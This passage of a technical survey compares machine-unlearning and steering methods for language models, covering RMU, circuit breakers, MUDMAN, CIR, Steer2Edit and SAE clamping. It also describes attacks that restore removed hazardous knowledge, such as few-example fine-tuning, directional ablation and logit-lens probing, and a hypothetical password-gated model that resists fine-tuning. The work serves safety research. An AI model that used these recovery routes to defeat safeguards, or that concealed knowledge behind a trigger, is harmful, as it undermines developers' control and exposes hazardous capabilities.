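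After training, the layers above $\ell$ receive nearly the same vector for any hazardous text in the prompt, so they have little information for predicting the next token. Dang and colleagues argue that the scores for possible next tokens become partly random, so the model gives wrong or nonsensical responses.

The direction $u$ has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this on Zephyr-7B with a related method. A fixed random vector lowered the model's WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5%, which is close to guessing, but drawing a new vector at every step unlearned nothing because the steps undid each other. Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss doesn't converge if the length of the activations exceeds $c$, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. Their variant adjusts $c$ to that length.

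Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do without a random target. They require only that activations on harmful text stop pointing the way they used to:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \max\left(0,\; \cos\left(h_\ell(x),\, h^0_\ell(x)\right)\right)$$

They train LoRA adapters on this loss and a retain loss like RMU's. The coefficient on the forget loss falls by half during training, while the coefficient on the retain loss rises from zero to match it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this training cut average compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten conditions, nine of them attacks. The model's score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. However, none of the attacks changed the model's weights, and O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking.

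The cosine can also fall without anything being removed, as Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Suppose the original activation is (1, 0) and training changes it to (1, 10). The cosine drops from 1 to about 0.1, but the original component is unchanged. They use the dot product instead, which stays at 1 in this example, so the change does not improve the training objective.

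RMU and circuit breakers define their losses on activations but store the result in weights. Gradient descent finds weights that produce the desired activations by themselves, so the developer can then discard $u$ and the frozen copy. The trained weights can also move the activations for text about pathogens to $cu$ while leaving those for a recipe alone.

### Training against perturbed activations

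An unlearned model may fail on every question its developer tries and still produce the answer when an unusual prompt shifts its activations slightly. Latent adversarial training searches for such shifts and trains the model to withstand them:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_f\big(\theta;\, h_\ell(x) + \delta\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

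The training program adds the vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the vector's length. In each round, the program first holds the weights fixed and adjusts $\delta$ to make the forgotten answer as probable as possible. It then fixes $\delta$ and adjusts the weights so that the answer stays improbable even with $\delta$ added. The released model runs without $\delta$.

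Searching over $\delta$ is easier than searching over prompts because $\delta$, unlike text, can change smoothly. One shift may also stand in for many prompts. But some shifts may not match the effect of any prompt, and training against those can reduce general ability for no benefit. Resistance to these shifts is also weak evidence that the model will resist fine-tuning, because adding one fixed $\delta$ for every input would be the same as changing a bias, and fine-tuning can change far more.

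### Choosing which weights to train

A developer can train only part of the model. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024; ICML 2025) reached the same conclusion for localized fine-tuning, but argue that another way of locating facts helps.

The recall of a fact can be divided into two stages, lookup and extraction. For a prompt about a basketball player, MLPs in fairly early layers perform the lookup by adding information about the sport to the vector for the player's name. Later components extract that information and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it, attribution patching, measure how much each component affects the output, so they can favor the extraction components. Training those components may block one route to the answer and leave the fact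 available through others.

Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so this method doesn't work for it. For that dataset, they identified the components that act directly on the output, then chose the MLPs with the largest effect through those components.

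The tasks used 1,567 athletes in three sports and facts from CounterFact. In most tasks, the model had to learn a false answer, such as a new sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one task, it only had to unlearn every athlete in a sport, with $-\log(1 - p)$ as the forget loss. The gradient of this loss fades as $p$ approaches zero, as NPO's does. The table shows the results for basketball, in percent.

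| Weights trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

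Training the weights chosen by attribution patching left a model that never gave the right sport in the original format but still picked it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs instead lowered this to 11%. Each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, and training all the MLPs or the whole model came close to that. The model with trained lookup MLPs therefore avoids the right answer more often than a model that guesses. These results are strong evidence against choosing weights by their effect on the output, but weaker evidence that training the lookup layers beats training everything.

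Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the model had to learn new sports for 16 or 64 athletes. Only those edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40%.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information if causal tracing had guided the unlearning, but only about 20% if the unlearning had trained the lookup layers. According to the paper's appendix, unlearning by training the whole model, all the MLPs or randomly chosen components was also competitive with training the lookup layers on this test. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

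Probes also found the least trace of the original sport after the researchers trained the lookup layers. This is partly expected, since they had chosen those layers using the same kind of probe.

### Blocking updates that would damage other skills

A developer can also decide during training which weights each step may change. In most methods, the forget loss does some damage and the retain loss repairs it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, argue that it is better to avoid the damage, because pretraining has already put the weights close to good values and finding them again is expensive. Their rule, disruption masking, compares the unlearning gradient $g_u$ with the retain gradient $g_r$ for each weight:

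$$g = m\,g_u, \qquad m = 1 \text{ if } g_u\,g_r > 0, \text{ and } m = 0 \text{ if not}$$

The product $g_u\,g_r$ is positive only when both gradients point the same way, so the step leaves every other weight unchanged.

For example, if three weights have gradients $g_u = (2, -1, 3)$ and $g_r = (1, 1, -2)$, a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_u$ raises the retain loss by about $5\eta$. Masking leaves only the first entry, $(2, 0, 0)$, and the step then lowers the retain loss by about $2\eta$. The method takes the signs of $g_r$ from a running average over many batches, so the mask doesn't depend on a single batch.

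MUDMAN combines masking with two other techniques. It rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because the gradient otherwise shrinks during training. It also computes that gradient on a copy of the model that is being trained to regain the forgotten skill, to simulate an attacker.

The researchers trained only the first matrix of each MLP, or the gating matrix in models that have one. Changes to the second MLP matrix and to the attention query and key matrices did a lot of damage and contributed little to unlearning. They think this is because the first matrix can switch a neuron off. An inactive neuron passes no activation forward and no gradient back, so further training can't easily change the weights on either side of it. But if so, the neuron's outgoing weights remain intact, which looks more like suppression than removal.

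Sondej and colleagues scored each method after a fixed amount of retraining on the material it was meant to remove. They removed Python coding from three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and tried to remove hazardous biology. MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against simulated attackers, and most of the gain came from masking. They left out TAR's first stage, so they compared MUDMAN with the core of TAR rather than the full method.

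The biology result was less impressive. A reader commenting on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* called it surprisingly weak. One of the researchers agreed that the drop in accuracy was underwhelming and blamed insufficient selectivity and training texts that overlapped little with the WMDP questions.

They reached this design after hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method raised the forget loss at first, but retraining typically restored the skill almost immediately. The next table lists the main ideas they rejected.

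| Idea | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjust activations or weights so that retraining has almost no gradient to work with | Worse than ordinary gradient-based unlearning |
| Zero out neurons that are active on the forget set and not on the retain set | Worse than training |
| Zero out individual weights by importance | Much better than zeroing neurons, but still worse than training |
| Allow only updates that shrink weights or activations | Didn't withstand retraining |
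| Lower only the score of the unwanted token | Sometimes helped, but unreliable across datasets |
| Remove the part of the unlearning gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient (A-GEM) | Helped, but less than masking |
| Change only a chosen percentage of weights, those least important to other skills | The best percentage was about 50, roughly what masking allows anyway |
| Circuit breakers | Helped a little, but didn't withstand retraining |
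| Locate the responsible weights once, before training | Worked well at first, then became outdated |

Most of these ideas were tested separately, on the 14-million-parameter model and Python code, so some might still work in combination or at a larger scale.

Tendencies were harder to remove. When the researchers tried to make a model unlearn cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse, masking helped somewhat and training against a simulated attacker didn't help. The same reader questioned whether unlearning a tendency differs from penalizing it in reinforcement learning. The researcher replied that simple gradient ascent is very similar to a negative reward, but that more selective updates could improve both.

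Masking individual weights still leaves some damage. Sondej and Yang computed the update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and found that it would unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The two sentences produce similar activations, $x$ and $x'$, so $x \cdot x'$ is large. One gradient step for the first sentence changes the output for the second by $\Delta W x' = -\eta g(x \cdot x')$, which is therefore large too. Because the update is the product $gx^\top$, the damage is spread along whole rows and columns of the matrix. Masking entire rows and columns lowered the ratio of damage to intended effect from 33% to 5%.

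Their method, CIR, removes the mean of $x$ and of $g$ before multiplying them, along with the directions in which each varies most across the forget texts (24 for activations and 36 for gradients). What remains is more specific to the fact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to RMU, on the grounds that changes along the main directions of variation are easy to reverse.

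Sondej and Yang report that, on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy measured after retraining by over 30 times as much as circuit breakers, the best alternative, while doing one-thirtieth of the damage to general performance. The difference in damage is largely a result of when they stopped training. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% and the other methods when it had risen by 3%, because at 0.1% the others had lowered accuracy by at most one point. They also wrote the forget set from the test questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CIR can remove facts a developer has listed, but not that it can remove knowledge of a field when the forget set is a collection of papers.

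### Side effects

On forgotten topics, models trained by gradient ascent tend to repeat words or write gibberish. Training a model to answer "I don't know" avoids this, but Zhang and colleagues found that such models also gave this answer to common-sense questions. With NPO and a retain loss, their model gave fluent, invented answers. These answers score well on TOFU because a model never trained on its fictional authors would also make something up. If the forgotten person were real, however, users would get a false biography with no warning. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a gentler alternative to RMU. It removes only the information that activations carry about the next token, whereas RMU collapses the activations to one point.

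Unlearning also damages related subjects. Li and colleagues, who introduced the WMDP questions, tested a close relative of RMU called CUT. Its target is the original activation plus a vector that represents the difference between a novice and an expert. On Zephyr-7B, CUT reduced the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while the average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, scores fell sharply in two MMLU subjects with introductory questions, virology and computer security. The model mostly kept its scores in college biology and college computer science.

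The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text because retain texts closer to the hazardous fields risked reteaching the model the hazardous material. But Wikipedia text gives the training algorithm little indication of which virology is harmless. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

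Unlearning may also make the model worse at learning new things. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, fine-tuned unlearned models on new tasks, including sorting news articles by topic. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss. The news scores come from the models that had unlearned information about invented authors.

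| | Retained facts, invented authors (%) | Retained facts, real people (%) | News sorting after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93.5 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Gradient difference | 89.4 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| RMU | 93.7 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| NPO | 87.3 | 56.3 | 83.5 |

All three methods did more damage when removing facts about real people, which the model had learned in pretraining. The two benchmarks use different measures and require different amounts of forgetting, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but NPO's loss of 33 points is a reason not to rely on TOFU alone. All three models also scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people. A model that had simply lost the facts would sometimes guess right, so training had probably taught these models to avoid the correct answers.

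Damage is hard to measure after a customer has fine-tuned the model. The customer's training changes answers outside the forget set, and the customer wanted some of those changes. If the developer compares the result with the model before fine-tuning, all of them count as damage. The paper proposes applying the same weight change to a reference model and comparing the two models.

Let $\theta_0$ be a model after ordinary unlearning, $\theta_\phi$ the same model with added protection against relearning, and $\Delta$ the weight change from fine-tuning. The usual comparison is between $\theta_\phi + \Delta$ and $\theta_0$. The proposed comparison replaces $\theta_0$ with $\theta_0 + \Delta$, so that the effects fine-tuning has on both models cancel out.

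The researchers used each comparison as the retain loss while training the protection. At the highest retain weight they tried, both versions resisted relearning about equally well. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten answers, the model trained with the usual reference scored 9.7 on the rest and the one trained with the matched reference scored 11.3, against 45.4 for a model without protection. But after fine-tuning, accuracy on news sorting was 74.4% with the usual reference and 84.6% with the matched one. The model trained with the usual reference had resisted relearning partly by becoming worse at learning in general.

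Comparing with the matched reference misses any damage from unlearning, because $\theta_0$ has already gone through that stage and the damage is in both models. To count it, a developer could instead compare with the original model after applying $\Delta$ to it, excluding the forget set from the comparison.

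## Steering, weight changes and unlearning compared on the same tasks

To choose between steering, a weight edit and unlearning, a developer needs results for all of them on the same model and task. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because most methods have a strength setting, and its values aren't comparable across methods. The table below shows invented results for two methods of reducing sycophancy. The unmodified model gives sycophantic answers 60% of the time and answers 80% of general questions correctly.

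| Strength (invented data) | Method A: sycophantic (%) | Method A: accuracy (%) | Method B: sycophantic (%) | Method B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 79 | 20 | 75 |
| 2 | 20 | 78 | 10 | 68 |
| 3 | 10 | 76 | 5 | 50 |

Reducing sycophancy to 20% lowers accuracy by 2 points with A and 5 with B. Reducing it to 10% lowers accuracy by 4 points with A and 12 with B. A therefore loses less accuracy at both levels, even though B seems far more effective at strength 1. A fair comparison matches the methods on suppression, preferably at several levels, because one method may be better for mild suppression and another for strong.

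Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each method, since a method tried at a hundred settings has an advantage over one tried at three. They should test on inputs unlike the ones they used to build the intervention. A steering vector built from multiple-choice questions may have little effect in a long conversation, and a fine-tuned model may have learned to behave well only in the format of its training examples.

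### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with eight ways of steering. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The researchers built the interventions, then gave Gemma everyday instructions and checked whether its answers included the concept.

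A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three grades is zero. An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over therefore scores badly, and so does a good answer that never mentions it.

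For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five other instructions. This gave steering an advantage, because they did not tune a strength for prompting or fine-tuning.

| Method | What it changes | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by a trained low-rank change | 0.741 |
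| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | All weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, by a trained low-rank change | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along one untrained direction | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Activations, along a ready-made direction | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead came mostly from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT scored about 0.77. The two methods were nearly tied on the smaller model.

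On this benchmark, training the direction mattered more than moving the change into the weights. ReFT-r1 and the difference of means both add a single direction at the same layer and use the same examples, but only ReFT-r1 trains its direction by gradient descent, and it scored 0.30 higher. LoRA, which changes the weights, beat ReFT-r1 by only 0.07 and lost to LoReFT, which acts on activations. These results fit the similar preference and utility curves that Xu and colleagues found for weight and activation changes. Training doesn't guarantee success, though, since another vector, trained on the responses that contained the concept, scored just 0.026.

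Like Yang and colleagues' comparison, AxBench only asks the model to add something, so it is weaker evidence about removing a habit.

### Better features for sparse autoencoders

Bad labels may partly explain the low score for sparse autoencoders. AxBench took its concepts from automatically written descriptions of what each feature represents, and a feature with the wrong description will steer the model toward the wrong thing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labeled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag themselves. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball". They filtered out features with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

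Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA on several forums, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues also tuned it for each concept.

Better labels probably explain some of the result, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new tags, which suggests that they were easier. The selection process picked concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature, but a developer who needs to remove sycophancy can't switch to a concept with a better one. The method also steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly.

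### A difference between two fine-tuned models

Fierro and Roger's *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) compares activation steering with a contrastive version of task arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite. If their weights are $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the edited model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

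Both copies learn roughly the same topics and writing style from their training data, so these largely cancel, whereas plain task arithmetic would subtract them along with the behavior.

Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy and, with the sign reversed, to make models misaligned. The weight change often carried over better than activation steering to inputs unlike the training data, and it controlled behavior more strongly before general ability declined. This is encouraging for weight edits, but the two methods differ in training as well as in where they make the change. The weight direction comes from two rounds of gradient descent, whereas a difference of average activations requires no training. AxBench found a large gap between trained and untrained directions even when both acted on activations.

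### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, come closer to a controlled test, because they build a steering vector once and use it both for steering and for editing weights. The edit applies separately to each attention head and each MLP neuron. If $W$ is the matrix through which one of these components writes to the residual stream, and $\hat v$ is the steering vector for that part of the layer, scaled to length 1, the change is

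$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top \hat v}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}.$$

Substituting $\hat k$ into the first formula gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}\,\hat v\hat v^\top W.$$

This is the weight edit for directional ablation with a different coefficient. It strengthens or weakens the component's existing output along $\hat v$, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token's activations.

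The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on how well the component's typical output lines up with the steering vector. With $\mu$ as the component's average input and $g = \cos(\hat v, W\mu)$,

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

The developer chooses $\rho$ and $\alpha$. For example, if $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a component with $g = 0.2$ gets $\lambda = 1$, one with $g = -0.2$ gets $\lambda = -1$, and any component with $g$ between −0.16 and 0.16 does not change.

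Sun and colleagues tested two models on each of three tasks: refusing harmful requests under attack, preferring true answers and shortening the model's reasoning. They ran three steering methods at a range of strengths and plotted each behavior against accuracy on unrelated tasks. At equal accuracy, the edits beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusals, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on length. The truthfulness edit also raised Llama-3-8B's score from 41.5% to 54.2% on a benchmark other than the one that supplied its examples.

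The next table compares the edit with two steering methods that also select individual components. The steering rows show settings that balance refusals against accuracy.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attacks refused (%) | Accuracy on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Inference-time intervention | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

The edited model refused 66.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 60.1% before editing, so it wasn't refusing everything. A steered model with about the same rate of false refusals refused only 60.5% of attacks.

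The edit can still greatly reduce a model's general ability. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it raised refusals of attacks from 66.6% to 97.0% but cut accuracy on other tasks from 51.8% to 35.7%. Steering at a moderate strength raised refusals to 78.9% and kept accuracy at 48.1%. A provider that cares a lot about general ability might prefer steering, unless a weaker edit does better.

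Tuning may account for some of the edit's lead. The researchers searched 125 combinations of three settings for the edit and then a finer grid, while the simplest steering methods had only their strength to tune. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the intervention's form, because they selected components separately for each method.

Choosing which components to edit seems to matter more than making the edit in the weights. When Sun and colleagues removed the rule that leaves most components unedited, the edited Llama-2-7B refused almost no attacks and scored 6.3% on other tasks. They held the other settings constant, so a weaker edit might have worked better, but editing the weights didn't in itself protect the model. Full fine-tuning on the examples of good behavior gave roughly the same trade-offs as steering, and a rank-one LoRA adapter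 had almost no effect. All these methods had few examples to learn from, and fine-tuning might well do better with more.

### Sparse autoencoders against RMU on hazardous knowledge

AxBench and Steer2Edit mostly concern tendencies and style. For removing knowledge, the closest comparison is between clamping sparse-autoencoder features and RMU, which trains the weights so that hazardous text produces a meaningless activation.

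Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, selected features that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features was active, they set it to a fixed negative value. They compared this method with 27 settings of RMU on Gemma 2 2B. To exclude most lucky guesses, they counted only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

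Both methods could suppress the biology answers to a similar degree. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than the other method did, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Which method looks better therefore depends on which side effect is measured.

One of their examples suggests that clamping a feature doesn't make a model act as if it had never learned the answer. They clamped a single feature related to natural selection while an older Gemma model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero changed nothing. Setting it to about −20 moved the model from over 99% probability on the right option to over 99% on one wrong option. A model that had never learned the answer would probably be less sure.

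Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions mattered by pushing the activations in random directions whenever the biology features became active. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B but just as well on the older model. In the older model, the autoencoder may therefore have served mainly to detect biology, and any large push may have been enough to spoil the answer.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) try to improve detection by checking the whole prompt before clamping any features. They compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active, and clamp only if it exceeds a threshold that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. To compare methods fairly, they tuned each one over many settings and, for their main results, considered only settings that kept at least 99% of the original accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions.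 *SAEBench* (2025) uses a similar rule. Under the 99% limit, Gemma 2 2B still answered 29.6% of the biology questions it had known with their method, compared with 50.0% after RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' clamping. Gradient ascent and NPO removed almost nothing, leaving 99.4% and 98.0%.

So the ranking of clamping and RMU reversed without any change in where clamping acts. But the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, where the detector should rarely switch on, so harmless questions about virology would be a harder test.

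In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference. Their strongest clamp lowered the biology score from 58.6% to 27.2%, while RMU lowered it to 31.5%. However, the clamp also lowered the score on selected MMLU subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%, and RMU did not lower it. Their combined measure put the clamp slightly ahead, but a developer who wants to preserve other skills could reasonably choose RMU. They also used harmless biology texts to select features for the clamp but Wikipedia text as RMU's retain set, so RMU had less information about which biology to keep.

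Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger advantage for training the weights on hazardous computer security in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. Their method, SSPU, is a version of RMU guided by an autoencoder. It takes RMU's random target from directions unrelated to the topic and penalizes weight changes outside the directions related to it. The table shows accuracy in percent on Gemma 2 2B.

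| | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.6 | 56.8 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 39.8 |
| Autoencoder steering, weaker | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Autoencoder steering, stronger | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

RMU and the stronger steering have the same security score, and at that equal level of suppression steering does much worse. But the steering method added one feature's direction at one of two strengths without checking whether the prompt concerned security, so it poorly represents the conditional methods. SSPU's better arithmetic score is more useful evidence than its lead over RMU in forgetting, which is hard to interpret because both forgetting scores are close to guessing.

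Wang and colleagues also rewrote the security questions as role-play, stories and other disguised forms. The model with weaker steering then scored 33 to 42%, while the SSPU model scored at most 25%, so SSPU worked better on unfamiliar wording. However, 42% is higher than the unmodified model's score on the original questions, so the rewriting may have made some questions easier.

A steering method with a gate can do much better than the one in that table. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's security score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score only from 58.9% to 58.1%, without changing any weights. CUT, the relative of RMU, had achieved similar results on this model by training its weights. The two results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that steering caused large losses in the SSPU paper because the method was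 crude, not because it acted on activations. But anyone who has the weights can still run the model without the gate.

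## How further training brings a suppressed behavior back

Fine-tuning a model, for example on a customer's company documents, changes its weights and often brings back behavior or knowledge that the developer had removed. That doesn't always mean it was still in the model. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, reports a test that fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set, the data it was meant to forget. The method did worse afterwards, but a model that had lost those facts would also learn them again from that data. To find out whether a removal worked, researchers have to distinguish between a model recovering what it still had and learning it again from the new training data.

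### Testing facts that the attacker never sees

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the forget set in two to test whether unlearning removes facts from the weights. The developer makes the model unlearn all the facts. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on one part, T, and measures its accuracy on the other part, V. The facts are independent, so learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If training on T brings back the answers in V, those answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

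The test approximates a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the correct answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, the information is gone when the two have no mutual information:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

If a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

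Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. Three came from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. The fourth consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. T had 628 facts and V had 157. The unlearning data were plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set. Their main measure was

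$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after training on T}}.$$

On all three sets of pretraining facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. On the birthdays, it was also high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

Even complete removal wouldn't bring the recovery rate to zero, because a model that knows nothing still guesses about a quarter of the answers correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after training on T. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is therefore close to complete removal. For pretraining facts, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

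Stronger unlearning didn't stop retraining from recovering the information. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the event dates was still high after retraining.

The birthday result is a reason to distrust benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. An early version of their paper reported that the birthdays came back too, but some names appeared more than once with different dates, and the result changed when they removed the duplicates.

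### Objections to the test

The invented birthdays may have been easy to remove because they were random, rather than because the model learned them late. A model has to memorize each random date separately, so training on some of them might not affect the others. But the exact years of historical events are also mostly unrelated to one another, and those came back about as readily as the other pretraining facts. Mixing invented birthdays into pretraining would better distinguish the two explanations.

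Another objection is that the test is too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter had been removed from a model, training it on a few facts about the books might be enough for it to infer the rest. This is possible when the facts are connected, which is why the facts in T and V have to be independent. If a model recovers a date that nobody could guess from other facts, the date was still stored in the model, and an attacker could recover it too.

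The test can also miss facts that are still in the weights. Retraining on T probably works by undoing a general tendency to withhold answers, so it might fail if a model suppressed each fact separately. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which left the dates intact in the first half. They used other birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to suppress some people's dates and keep giving others'. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But they expect that retraining might fail if the model used a different part of the network to suppress each fact.

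A low recovery rate is weaker evidence of removal when the method was designed to make fine-tuning difficult. For example, a developer could train a model to give hazardous facts only after a password and to resist any other attempt to bring them out, including fine-tuning. Training on T would then recover nothing, even though the model still stored every fact.

The test doesn't suit skills or tendencies, because their examples aren't independent. Someone who trains a model on half of a set of Python exercises will also teach it to do the other half.

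### Ten examples, or a single step

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on only ten examples from the retain set, to reduce the risk of re-teaching the material. They also tried to read the answers directly from the activations at each layer, a kind of probing called the logit lens. Their example of ordinary safety training was DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse the hazardous questions. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.4%.

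| Accuracy on hazardous biology (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or safety training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Read from the best layer's activations | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| After fine-tuning on ten retain examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

RMU resisted probing best and fine-tuning worst. This makes sense because RMU replaces the activations for hazardous text with a nearly meaningless vector. A probe finds little in them, but the layers above may still contain the knowledge and only lack a usable input. Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU model back to 64.7% by removing a direction from the activations at each layer. This changed no weights, so it can't have re-taught the model the subject.

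The ten examples came from the retain set, which covers general biology, so their subject was fairly close to the hazardous knowledge. The paper calls them unrelated to that knowledge, and they didn't overlap with the forget set. Training on a thousand retain examples fully restored the knowledge in all three models. After training on only ten, the NPO model recovered the least, but NPO had also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, whereas RMU had lowered it by only one point.

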